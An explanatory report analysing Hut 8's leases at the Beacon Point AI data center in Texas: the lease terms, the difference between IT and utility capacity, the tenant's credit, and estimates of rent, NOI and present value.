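# Lease terms and financial structure of Hut 8's Beacon Point AI data center deal

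## Hut 8, the Beacon Point site and the basics of data center leasing

Hut 8 Corp. is a Miami company that began as a bitcoin miner and now develops data centers. On 6 May 2026 it announced a 15-year lease for 352 megawatts (MW) of computing capacity at Beacon Point, a campus it is building in Nueces County, on the Gulf coast of Texas. Hut 8 (2026) valued the lease at $9.8 billion over the 15-year base term, and at about $25.1 billion if the tenant uses all three five-year renewal options. It did not name the tenant, describing it only as a "high-investment-grade company" that would train and run AI models at the site. Press reports have since pointed to Nvidia, the chip designer. The May lease covers Phase 1, about half of the campus. In July the same tenant leased the other half, Phase 2, for another $9.8 billion (Hut 8, 2026).

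### From mining bitcoin to leasing data centers

Bitcoin miners run halls of specialised chips, called ASICs, that continuously repeat one calculation. They earn new bitcoin roughly in proportion to their share of the network's computing power. They cannot control the price of bitcoin, and the reward halves about every four years. Electricity is the main cost they can control, so they became experienced at finding land where a utility would connect a very large load quickly and cheaply.

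Hut 8 was still largely in this business in the summer of 2025. That August, Hut 8 (2025) listed 1,020 MW of capacity at 15 sites in the United States and Canada. Five were bitcoin mining and hosting sites, five were conventional data centers in British Columbia and Ontario, four were power plants, and one was idle. The company also held 10,278 bitcoin, then worth about $1.2 billion.

American Bitcoin Corp. was an important customer at Hut 8's mining sites. The company was founded in March 2025 with Eric Trump and Donald Trump Jr., and Hut 8 held 80% of it at launch. American Bitcoin owns mining machines, which Hut 8 housed and powered. Hut 8 was therefore a kind of landlord before it signed any AI lease, but largely to its own subsidiary, and payments between a parent and a consolidated subsidiary cancel out in the group's accounts. Hut 8 reported only $1.5 million of revenue from housing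 machines in the second quarter of 2025. It expects Phase 1 of Beacon Point to bring in an average of $655 million a year from an outside tenant.

AI companies began to want the large grid connections that bitcoin miners already had. A large AI data center draws hundreds of megawatts, as a large mine does, and a utility may need years to study such a load and build the lines and substations for it. A developer with a signed connection agreement can therefore offer a tenant an earlier start than one with only land. Grid connections also move faster in Texas than in most coastal markets, according to The Next Web's *Hut 8 signs a 15-year, $9.8bn lease*.

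Mining buildings are harder to adapt for AI than the site and its power, which are what a miner can most readily sell to an AI company. Traditional mines stack their machines on shelves and cool them with forced air, whereas AI chips sit in dense racks that need liquid cooling. Hut 8 tried to narrow this gap at Vega, a 205 MW mining site that it first powered up in mid-2025. Hut 8 said it had designed its own system there to bring liquid directly to the chips, in racks drawing up to 180 kilowatts each. But Vega is still Tier I, the industry's lowest grade for backup and redundancy.

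Hut 8 first planned Beacon Point for American Bitcoin because it expected power to be available there soon, then switched the site to AI as demand for power grew. The site was greenfield, or undeveloped, land, so there was no mine to convert. The August 2025 announcement includes an unnamed Texas "Project 2" of 1,000 MW on the state's main grid, which matches Beacon Point in state, grid and size, although Hut 8 did not say they were the same project. Around the same time, the company counted only 430 MW of AI development opportunities, including River Bend in Louisiana. That total is too small to include a 1,000 MW campus, which is consistent with the company's account that it first planned Beacon Point for American Bitcoin.

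Hut 8 signed its first AI lease in December 2025, when Fluidstack, an AI cloud company, leased 245 MW at the River Bend site. Fluidstack's law firm, Cooley, announced the deal in *Fluidstack Announces $7 Billion Data Center Lease With Hut 8* (2025).

A year later, on 1 December 2026, Hut 8 announced a lease worth $7.2 billion over 18 years. It did not name the tenant, which develops frontier AI models and will use about 200 MW of power connections that were already live. On the same day it agreed to pay American Bitcoin up to about $460 million to give up its place at Hut 8's sites, and told it to remove mining machines using about 200 MW, according to secwatch.observer's *Hut 8 signs 18-year $7.2B lease with frontier AI developer* (2026). The matching size suggests that the new data center will use the power freed by removing those machines, but Hut 8 did not disclose where it will be built,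 so this is unconfirmed.

The two deals give a rough idea of what the power is worth to each kind of user. CoinLab's *American Bitcoin to get up to $460M from Hut 8* (2026) reports that American Bitcoin expects about $243 million for moving the machines covered by the notice, most of it in instalments over three years. Hut 8 expects the new lease to produce an average of about $400 million a year, before construction and financing costs.

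After the new deal, Hut 8 put the base-term value of all its AI leases at about $35.4 billion. EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out* (2026) pointed out that this does not match the sum of the $26.6 billion in the company's November filing and the new lease's $7.2 billion, which is $33.8 billion. Hut 8 called the increase 26%, which implies a starting total of about $28.1 billion, so most of the $1.6 billion gap seems to come from the earlier leases.

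### What the landlord builds and what the tenant brings

In a lease of this kind, the landlord supplies a building with power and cooling, and the tenant supplies the computers. *Hut 8 signs about $10 billion AI data center lease in Texas* (Sriram, 2026), published by Reuters, reported that the tenant will install the computing equipment itself. Announcements of the deal can obscure this division. Hut 8 writes of delivering an "AI factory", and Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026) described the company as providing computing power.

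Several other companies are involved on the landlord's side. AEP Texas, a subsidiary of the utility American Electric Power, connects the campus to the grid. Jacobs, an engineering firm, manages design, purchasing and construction, and Vertiv supports critical systems such as power and cooling equipment. Hut 8's contract with Jacobs for Phase 1 alone is worth several billion dollars, according to King & Spalding (2026), the law firm that negotiated it for Hut 8. The building follows Nvidia's DSX reference design so that it suits the dense racks that hold Nvidia's newest chips.

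Nueces County was in a Stage 3 drought when *Beacon Point AI* (Hofmann, 2026) reported Hut 8's promise that the site would use no municipal water for cooling. The cooling system is designed as a closed loop, which circulates the same liquid instead of evaporating fresh water.

This split also divides the risks. Hut 8 must finance and complete the building, and is the first to bear the consequences if the project runs late or over budget. The tenant buys the chips and bears the loss if they become outdated in a few years. Once the building is in use, the tenant also pays most of its running costs, because the lease is triple-net, and owes rent whether or not it uses the capacity (take-or-pay). By leasing instead of mining, Hut 8 gives up any gain from a rising bitcoin price in exchange for rent fixed by contract.

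### IT capacity and utility capacity

Data center companies count megawatts in two ways, and mixing them up leads to errors of 30% or more. IT capacity is the power available to the computing equipment. Utility capacity is the power the grid connection can deliver to the whole site, which covers the computing equipment as well as cooling, voltage conversion losses and other non-computing uses.

Phase 1 has 352 MW of IT capacity and needs about 500 MW of utility capacity. Computers account for about 70% of the connection, and the remaining roughly 148 MW covers cooling, other systems and any spare margin. The ratio is slightly higher at River Bend, at 74%, with 245 MW of IT capacity on 330 MW of utility capacity. The River Bend figures come from subtracting Beacon Point from the totals Hut 8 reported for both campuses in July 2026, which were 949 MW of IT capacity and 1,330 MW of utility capacity.

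The Next Web's report on the May lease illustrates the confusion between IT capacity and utility capacity. It put the capacity left for later phases at about 650 MW, which equals the 1,000 MW grid connection minus 352 MW of IT capacity. Hut 8 said 500 MW of utility capacity was left, enough for one more building of the same size, and Phase 2 used all of it.

The 200 MW in the December 2026 lease is utility capacity. If the ratios at the other two campuses hold there, the tenant will have about 140 to 150 MW for its computers. That would make the deal well under half the size of Phase 1, whereas a direct comparison of the two headline numbers would put it somewhat over half.

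IT capacity depends on the data hall's design as well as the grid connection. Hut 8 first designed the Phase 1 data hall for 224 MW and later raised this to 352 MW, a 57% increase, on the same land and within the same utility allotment. It attributes the increase to the denser racks in Nvidia's design. Denser racks save floor space but do not increase the power supply, so the earlier design presumably left a good part of the 500 MW unused.

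### Net operating income

Hut 8 describes the value of its leases mainly in terms of net operating income (NOI), which is rent minus the operating costs that the landlord cannot pass on to the tenant. NOI is measured before head-office overheads, depreciation, interest and tax. A data center that costs billions to build can therefore have a very high NOI and a much smaller profit, particularly if the landlord borrowed most of the money.

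Hut 8 expects Phase 1 to generate net operating income (NOI) of $9.8 billion over the base term, an average of $655 million a year once the site is fully running. The total equals the contract value to the nearest hundred million dollars, so Hut 8 assumes that the tenant will cover nearly all operating costs. That is reasonable under a triple-net lease, but the company warns that it may incur unforeseen costs that it cannot recover. It also notes that other landlords may calculate NOI differently, which limits comparisons between companies.

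### Why the tenant's credit rating matters

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to pay its debts in full and on time. The three main agencies are S&P, Fitch and Moody's. S&P and Fitch use the same letters, while Moody's uses its own. Investment grade covers the ten steps, or notches, from BBB− up to AAA.

| S&P and Fitch | Moody's | Usual description |
|---|---|---|
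| AAA | Aaa | Highest quality |
| AA+, AA, AA− | Aa1, Aa2, Aa3 | Very strong |
| A+, A, A− | A1, A2, A3 | Strong |
| BBB+, BBB, BBB− | Baa1, Baa2, Baa3 | Adequate; lowest band of investment grade |
| BB+ and below | Ba1 and below | Speculative grade, or "junk" |

Hut 8 describes the Beacon Point tenant as "high investment grade," a term it uses for credit ratings of AA− or better, the top four notches. This is a much stronger claim than "investment grade" alone, which also includes companies one downgrade away from junk.

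The tenant's credit rating matters because Hut 8 borrows to build. It must pay for the building before it collects any rent, and its lenders expect to be repaid from that rent over many years, so they are lending largely against the tenant's promise to pay. If the tenant failed, the landlord would have a large debt and a very specialised building, and would need to find a new tenant at the market rent of the time. A stronger tenant generally allows the landlord to borrow more against the same rent, or at a lower interest rate.

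River Bend's tenant, Fluidstack, is a young company whose credit was not strong enough on its own, so Google agreed to provide a backstop, a promise to pay if Fluidstack does not. The backstop covers the rent and the costs passed through to the tenant, according to Opportunity Louisiana's *Hut 8 Selects Southeast Louisiana*, and runs for the base term, according to EconoTimes. S&P and Fitch rated the River Bend debt BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating.

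Hut 8 has mentioned no backstop for the tenant's lease at Beacon Point. In June, it sold $4.25 billion of bonds for Phase 1, which Moody's rated Baa2 (Hut 8, 2026). That rating is equivalent to BBB and one notch above River Bend's, but at least five notches below the rating Hut 8 ascribes to the tenant. Lenders face risks unrelated to the tenant's ability to pay, especially that construction could run late or cost too much.

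### Timeline

- 17 December 2025: Hut 8 and Fluidstack announce the River Bend lease in Louisiana, Hut 8's first for an AI data center.
- 6 May 2026: Hut 8 announces the Phase 1 lease at Beacon Point.
- 9 June 2026: Hut 8 closes the $4.25 billion bond sale that finances Phase 1.
- 20 July 2026: Hut 8 announces the Phase 2 lease, with the same tenant.
- 10 August 2026: Hut 8 (2026) affirms its commitment to responsible development after a directive from Texas governor Greg Abbott.
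- 1 December 2026: Hut 8 announces the 18-year, $7.2 billion lease with a developer of frontier AI models.

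## What Hut 8 has disclosed about the lease terms

Under the Phase 1 lease, the tenant bears most of the risk of running the data center and keeping it in use, and it cannot end the lease early just because its plans change. Hut 8 bears the risk that it delivers the building late, or that the tenant stops paying or leaves after 15 years. The size of those risks depends partly on clauses Hut 8 did not describe when it announced the deal.

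### Where the terms come from

The lease does not appear to be public. The terms below come from Hut 8's announcement of 6 May, its first-quarter results of the same day, and the earnings call that followed.

| Term | What Hut 8 disclosed | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Triple-net | The tenant pays operating expenses, taxes and insurance | Announcement, with detail on the call |
| Take-or-pay | The tenant owes rent whether or not it uses the capacity | Results and call |
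| No termination for convenience | The tenant cannot end the lease early without cause | Call |
| Base term | 15 years | Announcement |
| Rent escalator | Base rent rises 3% a year | Announcement |
| Renewal options | Three, of five years each | Announcement |
| Right of first offer | Hut 8 must offer the tenant the rest of the campus before other companies | Call |

The evidence that the lease is take-or-pay and bars early termination is a little weaker than the evidence for the other terms. Hut 8 mentioned neither term in the lease announcement. In its quarterly results, Hut 8 (2026) described $16.8 billion of "triple-net, take-or-pay" revenue from River Bend and Beacon Point combined. On the *HUT Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Asher Genoot said the company's contracts have no termination for convenience. He too was speaking of both leases together, answering questions from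 Hut 8's own moderator. He also told analysts that Beacon Point has exactly the same structure as River Bend, so there is no particular reason to think either term applies only to River Bend.

Hut 8's later securities filings add little about the clauses. US-listed companies use Form 8-K to report important events between their quarterly reports. Hut 8's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) of 4 June refers to a "Data Center Lease Agreement", but its only attachment is a set of financial illustrations for bond investors. The *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) of 20 July, on the Phase 2 lease, has only the press release attached. Hut 8 filed this report under "Other Events", a heading for news that a company chooses to report.

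The December 2026 filing includes the heading "Entry into a Material Definitive Agreement", according to secwatch.observer. Under that heading, a company must summarise an agreement's main terms. But the filing also covers Hut 8's revised contracts with American Bitcoin, so the heading may refer to those instead.

Genoot said that Hut 8 decided after River Bend to stop naming tenants, even if they don't mind being named, because publicity makes it easier for outsiders to comment on its deals. He said that private developers sign similar leases without announcing them. He also said that Hut 8 discussed the Beacon Point terms in some depth to show investors that it could repeat the River Bend deal.

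### Operating costs

Under the triple-net structure, the tenant pays any increase in property tax, insurance or maintenance costs. Genoot told Chris Brendler, an analyst at Rosenblatt Securities, that Hut 8 pays only to maintain the building's structural frame and the landscaping, and that more than 99.9% of revenue becomes NOI. On an average of $655 million a year, that implies Hut 8's annual costs at the site are less than about $0.7 million.

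This is very little for a building of this size, and it covers only operating costs. Some of the cooling units, transformers and backup equipment will probably need replacing within 15 years. Genoot's answer implies that the tenant would pay for that too. But Hut 8's definition of NOI deducts only operating expenses, so a major replacement treated as capital spending would not change NOI even if Hut 8 paid for it.

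Electricity is likely to be one of the largest running costs. Genoot said Hut 8 has no exposure to short-term power prices under the leases, which implies the tenant bears them. He did not say whether the tenant will buy the power itself or reimburse Hut 8 for it. If Hut 8 buys the power, it needs enough cash to cover the bills until the tenant pays. At an illustrative price of $50 per megawatt-hour, a site drawing 500 MW around the clock would have a power bill of about $18 million a month.

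### Unused capacity and early exit

Take-or-pay and the bar on termination for convenience both protect Hut 8 if the tenant needs less computing power, but either term alone would protect it much less. Take-or-pay would guarantee only one year's rent if the tenant could cancel with a year's notice, and a tenant that could not cancel could still pay very little by switching off its machines if rent depended on use.

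Genoot explained the terms by saying that he believes demand for AI computing will keep growing, but spends more time asking what happens if he is wrong. With both clauses, a slump in AI demand would first hurt the tenant, which would be paying for halls it did not need. The two sides could still agree on an early exit, but the tenant would have to offer Hut 8 enough to accept one.

### The rent escalator

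Base rent rises by a fixed 3% a year regardless of inflation, so Hut 8 bears the risk of high inflation and the tenant bears the risk of low inflation. If inflation ran at 5% throughout, the rent in year 15 would be worth about 24% less in real terms than the rent in year 1. If inflation ran at 2%, it would be worth about 15% more.

At Beacon Point the tenant pays almost all of the operating costs, so high inflation would reduce what Hut 8's income can buy but not the dollar amount. Inflation would do more damage to a landlord that paid its own operating costs, because those could rise by more than 3% a year and reduce its margin.

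### Renewal options and the right of first offer

The tenant holds the three renewal options. After 15 years it can stay for another five or leave, and it has the same choice after 20 and 25 years. If market rents are above the renewal rent when an option comes due, the tenant has good reason to renew, and Hut 8 misses the higher rent. If market rents are lower, the tenant can leave or use the threat of leaving to negotiate a reduction.

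Hut 8's December 2026 lease gives its tenant fewer chances to leave. The lease has two 10-year options, so the tenant can leave only after 18 or 28 years.

The Phase 1 tenant also received a right of first offer on the rest of the campus, with a short period of exclusivity. Genoot disclosed this when Steve Glagola, an analyst at KBW, asked why the tenant had not leased the whole site at once. A right of first offer is less valuable than a fixed-price option because the tenant still has to negotiate terms with the landlord. It limited Hut 8's freedom to market Phase 2 until July, when the same tenant leased it. Benzinga's *Hut 8 Enters 15-Year, $9.8B Capacity Lease For 352MW* (2026) reports that the second lease has "substantially the same terms" as the first.

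### An example: half the halls stand idle

Phase 1 will have six data halls. Suppose that in year 4 the tenant needs only three of them, and that property tax and insurance together rise from $50 million to $65 million (both figures are invented). The estimated rent that year is about $576 million, assuming that rent starts on all six halls at the same time, rises 3% a year, and totals $9.8 billion over 15 years.

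| Year 4 | All six halls in use | Three halls idle, tax and insurance up |
|---|---|---|
| Base rent the tenant owes | $576 million | $576 million |
| Property tax and insurance the tenant owes | $50 million | $65 million |
| Total, before power and other running costs | $626 million | $641 million |
| Hut 8's own site costs | Under $0.6 million | Under $0.6 million |
| Hut 8's NOI | About $576 million | About $576 million |

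Hut 8 earns the same in both cases. The tenant's total cost rises by only $15 million, but it gets half as much computing, so its cost per megawatt in use roughly doubles, from about $1.8 million to $3.6 million. The tenant would save electricity in the idle halls, although some cooling and maintenance would probably have to continue.

Hut 8 would earn much less if rent depended on use and the landlord paid tax and insurance. At the same rent per hall, it would collect $288 million and pay out $65 million, leaving about $223 million before its other costs. The comparison shows how quickly income could fall without the actual lease's clauses, but it exaggerates their value because a real lease of that kind would charge more per hall to make up for the risk.

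### What take-or-pay does not cover

Bloomberg Law described the lease as worth "at least" $9.8 billion. That fairly describes the tenant's commitment, but Hut 8 could receive less if it fails to deliver the building or the tenant cannot pay. Take-or-pay requires the tenant to pay for the building after Hut 8 delivers it, but does not require the tenant to stay beyond the base term.

If the tenant became insolvent, Hut 8 would probably not recover all the remaining rent. US bankruptcy law lets a tenant reject a lease and caps the landlord's claim for future rent at one year's rent or the rent for 15% of the remaining term, whichever is greater, with an upper limit of three years. If the tenant in the example went bankrupt at the end of year 4, about $7.6 billion of rent would remain. Hut 8 could claim roughly $1 billion of that and might recover only part of its claim, though it could also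 collect rent from a new tenant if it found one.

In the June 8-K, Hut 8 said the tenant was rated AA− or better "as of the date" of the filing. A company with that rating is very unlikely to default soon, but the lease runs into the 2040s, and a tenant's rating can fall a long way in that time. Some leases require a tenant to post cash or a bank guarantee if its rating drops below a set level, but Hut 8 did not mention such a clause in the announcement or on the call.

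A tenant normally starts paying rent when the landlord hands over usable space. If this lease works that way, each month's delay in delivering the whole building would hold back about $44 million of first-year rent. Hut 8 might collect that money later if the 15-year term starts at handover, but it would still have to pay interest in the meantime.

Genoot told analysts that "the delayed damages are not the issue. The issue is credibility." This suggests that the leases also include payments for late delivery, but he gave no amounts. A customer had told him that a delay could leave tens of billions of dollars of chips idle. Ordinary late-delivery payments would cover only a small part of such a loss, so a tenant in that position might also want the right to cancel after a long delay, which a bar on termination for convenience would not rule out.

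Hut 8 can pass some of this risk on to its contractors. Genoot said that the contractors, including Jacobs, have delivery obligations that match Hut 8's commitments to customers. He did not say what they would owe if they failed to deliver or whether their liability is capped, and how well Hut 8 is protected depends on both.

Hut 8 could also deliver on time but with less capacity than planned. Genoot said redesigning the data hall from 224 MW to 352 MW raised the base-term value from $6.2 billion to $9.8 billion. Both figures work out to just under $28 million per megawatt, so the rent seems to depend on IT capacity, and a shortfall would probably reduce it.

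The tenant's obligation to pay ends with the base term unless it renews. Of the $25.1 billion headline figure, $15.3 billion depends on the tenant choosing to renew three times.

### Terms missing from the announcement and the call

The announcement and the call leave several other clauses unexplained.

| Clause | What is unknown |
|---|---|
| Start of the term | Whether the 15 years run from the first hall, the last hall, or separately for each |
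| Late delivery | The size of the payments, any cap, and whether a long delay lets the tenant cancel |
| Termination for cause | Which failures by Hut 8 would let the tenant leave, and how long Hut 8 would have to correct them |
| Parent guarantee | Whether the rated company signed the lease itself or stands behind a subsidiary that did |
| Assignment and subletting | Whether the tenant can pass the lease or the space to another company, and whether it would stay liable |
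| Service-level credits | Whether rent falls after failures of power or cooling |
| Damage to the building | Whether rent continues while Hut 8 repairs damage from a storm or fire |
| Renewal rent | Whether the lease fixes the rent or sets it by the market at the time |

Large companies often sign leases through subsidiaries with few assets, in which case the parent's credit rating is of little use to Hut 8 unless the parent has guaranteed the lease. Hut 8's wording suggests that the Beacon Point tenant is not such a subsidiary. The June 8-K describes the tenant itself as the company rated AA− or better. In July, Hut 8 said that all its AI capacity was "leased to or backstopped by" investment-grade companies. River Bend has the known backstop, from Google, which leaves Beacon Point as the site leased directly to an investment-grade company. This is reasonable evidence, though a company could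 also use those words loosely about a subsidiary with a parent guarantee.

The subletting terms would matter most in a case like the example above. A tenant with three idle halls could recover some of its costs by letting another company use them. Hut 8 would lose little if the original tenant stayed liable for the rent. If the tenant could transfer the whole lease and be released from liability, Hut 8 might have to rely on a financially much weaker company for the rent. This is relevant to Beacon Point because press reports suggest that the tenant is taking the space for another company to use.

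Service-level credits may matter less here than at most data centers. A landlord that runs the power and cooling usually promises a certain level of reliability and gives up some rent if it falls short. Genoot said Hut 8 has to pay only for the frame and landscaping, so the tenant may be running the power and cooling itself, which would leave Hut 8 with less to promise. But Genoot was describing who pays, and the tenant could be paying for maintenance that Hut 8 carries out.

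The $25.1 billion total equals 30 years of rent rising by 3% a year, with the increases continuing after renewal. The lease may set the renewal rent this way, or Hut 8 may have assumed these increases to produce a headline figure. If the lease instead resets the rent to the market level at renewal, the total could be well above or below $25.1 billion.

### Changes since May

The parties seem to have amended the Phase 1 lease at least once by early June. In its 8-K of 4 June, Hut 8 defined the lease as the agreement "as amended" but described no change. Lawyers sometimes use that phrase out of habit, to cover any later amendments. It could also refer to the redesign of the data hall. Genoot said the increase to 352 MW had happened within the previous few months, and the moderator called the Beacon Point lease "signed and upsized". The parties may therefore have signed a smaller lease and enlarged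 it before the May announcement, but Hut 8 has not confirmed this.

It is unclear what the amendment changed, but the main figures were the same in July as in May. Hut 8 valued the two Beacon Point leases together at $19.6 billion over their base terms and $50.2 billion with all renewals, each twice the original Phase 1 figure.

A later change is harder to rule out because the base-term value of the earlier leases rose by about $1.6 billion without explanation. Hut 8 (2026) still gave the old total on 4 August, so the rise came between then and December.

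The total including renewals hardly changed. secwatch.observer puts it at about $89.1 billion in December, including up to $21.3 billion from the new lease, which leaves $67.8 billion for the earlier leases. Subtracting July's $50.2 billion for Beacon Point leaves $17.6 billion for River Bend. This is close to the $17.9 billion that River Bend's $7 billion lease would reach with 15 years of renewals and rent still rising 3% a year.

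The other totals were also steady. Expected annual NOI from the earlier leases was about $1.8 billion, compared with "more than $1.75 billion" in July, and their utility capacity was still about 1,330 MW. Extra capacity would have raised the 1,330 MW figure, and a general rent increase should have raised both annual NOI and the total with renewals.

The numbers would fit if some years had moved from the renewal periods into the base terms. The rent would stay the same, but the tenant would have committed to more of it. One more committed year on each Beacon Point lease would add about $1.6 billion, because rent in year 16 would be about $820 million per phase. Moving two to three years into the base term at River Bend would have a similar effect.

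This explanation may be wrong. A 16-year base term would not fit neatly with three five-year options, and Hut 8 may instead have changed how it counts base-term value. The secwatch.observer summary gives no reason for the increase. A change to Beacon Point's base term is therefore unconfirmed, and the July figures of 15 years and $9.8 billion for each phase are still the best evidence for that campus.

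## What the $9.8 billion and $25.1 billion figures mean

The $9.8 billion is the undiscounted total of 15 years of rent. The $25.1 billion is the total over 30 years if the tenant renews three times and the rent keeps rising. Discounted to the day rent begins, the 15 years of committed rent are worth about $6.1 billion. The rent starts at about $125 a month per kilowatt of IT capacity, close to the rent at River Bend and well below the rent in Hut 8's December 2026 lease.

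The totals are Hut 8's own figures. The yearly rents, present values and rents per kilowatt below are estimates calculated from them.

### The rent year by year

The total, the 15-year term and the 3% escalator are enough to estimate the rent schedule, assuming that all 352 MW start paying on the same day. If the first year's rent is R, the rent in year t is

R × 1.03^(t − 1)

and the total over n years is

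R × (1.03^n − 1) ÷ 0.03

Over 15 years, the second formula comes to about 18.6 × R. Dividing $9.8 billion by 18.6 gives a first-year rent of about $527 million, which rises to about $797 million in year 15 after fourteen increases of 3%.

| Year | Rent that year | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $527 million | $0.53 billion |
| 5 | $593 million | $2.80 billion |
| 10 | $688 million | $6.04 billion |
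| 15 | $797 million | $9.80 billion |

Hut 8 receives 29% of the money in the first five years and 38% in the last five. It usually quotes the average, $655 million a year, but the first year's rent is about 20% below that, and rent does not exceed the average until year 9.

Even the first-year rent for Phase 1 is large relative to Hut 8's current revenue. On the May earnings call, Hut 8 reported revenue of $71 million for the first quarter of 2026, nearly all of it from its computing business, which is mainly bitcoin mining. At that rate, its annual revenue would be $284 million, a little over half of Phase 1's first-year rent.

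The halls will open in stages, which could affect the first year's rent much more than the total. If the six halls opened two months apart and the 15 years ran from the first opening (both assumptions are invented), Hut 8 would collect only about $314 million in year 1. The full rent would then have to be about 2% higher than the estimate above to reach the same $9.8 billion. However, the $655 million is an average for the site once it is fully running, and 15 times that is slightly more than $9.8 billion, so Hut 8 seems to count 15 full years of rent for every hall.

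### How three renewals make $25.1 billion

If rent keeps rising by 3% a year after year 15, the three renewals add about $15.3 billion.

| Period | Years | Rent, first to last year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base term | 1–15 | $527 million to $797 million | $9.80 billion |
| First renewal | 16–20 | $821 million to $924 million | $4.36 billion |
| Second renewal | 21–25 | $952 million to $1,071 million | $5.05 billion |
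| Third renewal | 26–30 | $1,103 million to $1,242 million | $5.86 billion |
| All 30 years | 1–30 | $527 million to $1,242 million | $25.07 billion |

Extending the 3% escalator through every renewal gives a total that rounds to Hut 8's $25.1 billion. The total would be $21.8 billion if rent stayed at its year-15 level after the base term, $23.9 billion if it rose 2% a year, and $26.4 billion if it rose 4%. Hut 8 therefore almost certainly used the 3% escalator to calculate its upper figure, but this does not establish that the lease sets renewal rent the same way.

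The same calculation works for the December 2026 lease. Its $7.2 billion over 18 years, with a 3% escalator, implies a first-year rent of about $308 million. Extending that schedule through both 10-year options, to year 38, gives $21.3 billion, the same total that secwatch.observer reports from the filing. Hut 8 seems to use this method routinely.

The method makes totals with renewals look large, especially when the options are long. Phase 1's options multiply its base-term value by about 2.6, while the December lease's options nearly triple its value. Compounding from the rent escalator also accounts for $9.3 billion of the Phase 1 total, since thirty years of rent at a flat $527 million would come to $15.8 billion.

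The later renewal periods are less likely than the first because the tenant can reach them only by renewing each time. If the chance of renewal were 70% each time (an invented figure), the expected rent from the three periods would be $7.5 billion, about half of the $15.3 billion they add to the headline total. The third period, the largest in dollars, would have only a 34% chance of happening.

### Why contract value and NOI are almost equal

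Rent and NOI both round to $9.8 billion because the tenant pays nearly all the operating costs. Genoot said that more than 99.9% of revenue becomes NOI, which implies that Hut 8's site costs are less than $10 million over the base term. That amount is too small to show in totals rounded to the nearest $100 million.

If Hut 8 treats Phase 1 as an ordinary operating lease, US accounting rules will spread the fixed rent increases evenly over the term. Hut 8 would then report revenue of about $653 million a year from the start, close to the $655 million average. Its cash rent would be about $126 million lower than that in year 1 and about $144 million higher in year 15, so investors will need to look at cash flow as well as revenue in the early years.

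### What NOI leaves out

The biggest cost missing from NOI is construction. Genoot told analysts to expect $9 million to $11 million per megawatt, the same range as at River Bend, but did not say whether he meant IT or utility capacity. The total would be $3.2 billion to $3.9 billion based on 352 MW of IT capacity, or $4.5 billion to $5.5 billion based on 500 MW of utility capacity.

River Bend's financing suggests, but does not prove, that Genoot's range is per megawatt of utility capacity. Hut 8's finance chief, Sean Glennan, said the $3.25 billion River Bend bond covers about 95% of the project's cost, which puts the total at about $3.4 billion. That is $14 million per megawatt of IT capacity, or $10.4 million per megawatt of utility capacity. Only the second figure falls within Genoot's range. But the $3.4 billion may include interest during construction and other financing costs that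 Genoot left out, in which case he could still have meant IT capacity.

Depending on the answer, Phase 1's average annual NOI would be between 12% and 21% of its construction cost, and its first-year rent would be between 10% and 17%. The lower end would still cover the construction cost several times over in 30 years, but it would leave less room for overruns in the first few years.

To see roughly how much interest and the other excluded costs matter, suppose the building costs $4.25 billion, the amount Hut 8 borrowed for it in June, and the company writes it off evenly over 30 years.

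| First full year, illustrative | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue, spread evenly over the base term | $653 million |
| Interest at 6.129% on $4.25 billion | −$260 million |
| Depreciation | −$142 million |
| Left before head-office costs and tax | $251 million |

In this example, the project's profit before overheads and tax is less than 40% of its NOI. Interest would fall as Hut 8 repaid the debt, so profit would rise even though reported revenue stayed flat. Head-office costs are harder to allocate to one lease. Genoot said they were rising mainly because Hut 8 was hiring for future projects, and that it would need far fewer people to manage only the leases it had already signed.

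Hut 8 does not publish a reconciliation between expected NOI and operating income, the closest standard accounting measure. It says estimating the missing items would suggest more precision than it has. That is a fair point for a building still under construction, but without the reconciliation, outsiders have to make their own assumptions about the lease's profitability.

### What the rent is worth today

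A dollar due in 15 years is worth less than a dollar today, because money received now can earn a return in the meantime. To find the present value of the lease, one divides each year's rent by (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate and t is the number of years until the payment, and adds up the results. For rent that grows by 3% a year for 15 years, the sum simplifies to

R ÷ (r − 0.03) × [1 − (1.03 ÷ (1 + r))^15]

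The base-term rent is worth about $6.1 billion at the start of the term when discounted at 6.129%, the interest rate on the June construction bond. This assumes one payment at the end of each year. If the tenant pays evenly through the year, which is more usual, the value is about $6.3 billion.

The bond rate is a low discount rate to use for Hut 8's shareholders. Bondholders have first claim on the rent, while shareholders receive what is left and bear more of any loss. They normally want a higher return for that risk, and a higher discount rate reduces the present value.

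The value was also lower when Hut 8 signed the lease, because rent was still more than a year away. The Energy Mag's *Hut 8 Surges 30% After Landing Second AI Data Center Lease* (2026) gives the third quarter of 2027 as the target for the first hall. The table assumes all the rent starts at the end of that quarter, which is optimistic for the later halls. It also shows the effect of starting a year later.

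| Discount rate | Value when rent starts | Value in May 2026, rent from end of September 2027 | Value in May 2026, rent a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.129% | $6.1 billion | $5.6 billion | $5.3 billion |
| 8% | $5.4 billion | $4.8 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 10% | $4.7 billion | $4.1 billion | $3.8 billion |

On these assumptions, the lease was worth roughly $4 billion to $5.6 billion at signing if Hut 8 delivered on time. This is the value of the rent before subtracting what Hut 8 still had to pay for the building.

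A year's delay reduces the value by about $0.3 billion at any of these rates. This assumes the lease still runs for the full 15 years, starting a year later. If the lease had a fixed end date instead, Hut 8 would also lose a year of rent. Neither case includes the extra interest and construction costs from a delay.

Discounting shrinks the renewals more than the base term because they come later. Even if the tenant were certain to renew, the three renewal terms would be worth about $3.9 billion when rent starts if discounted at 6.129%, and about $1.8 billion at 10%. The renewals make up 61% of the $25.1 billion, but only 39% of the present value at the lower rate and 27% at the higher one.

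### Rent per kilowatt

Landlords and analysts often compare data center leases by monthly rent per kilowatt, which removes the effect of size. Phase 1 has 352,000 kilowatts of IT capacity, so a first-year rent of $527 million is about $125 per kilowatt a month. The average over the base term is about $155, and the rent in year 15 is about $189.

Using utility capacity would give $88 for the first year. That would make Phase 1 look misleadingly cheap, because competing leases are usually quoted by IT capacity.

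On the May call, Needham analyst John Todaro asked why Hut 8's lease rates looked so attractive next to those of some listed competitors. Genoot answered that on some deals Hut 8 could probably push for an extra $5 to $10 per kilowatt a month, but prefers terms that both sides consider fair. On a lease the size of Phase 1, the increase would add 4% to 8% to the rent, or about $0.4 billion to $0.8 billion over 15 years with the escalator.

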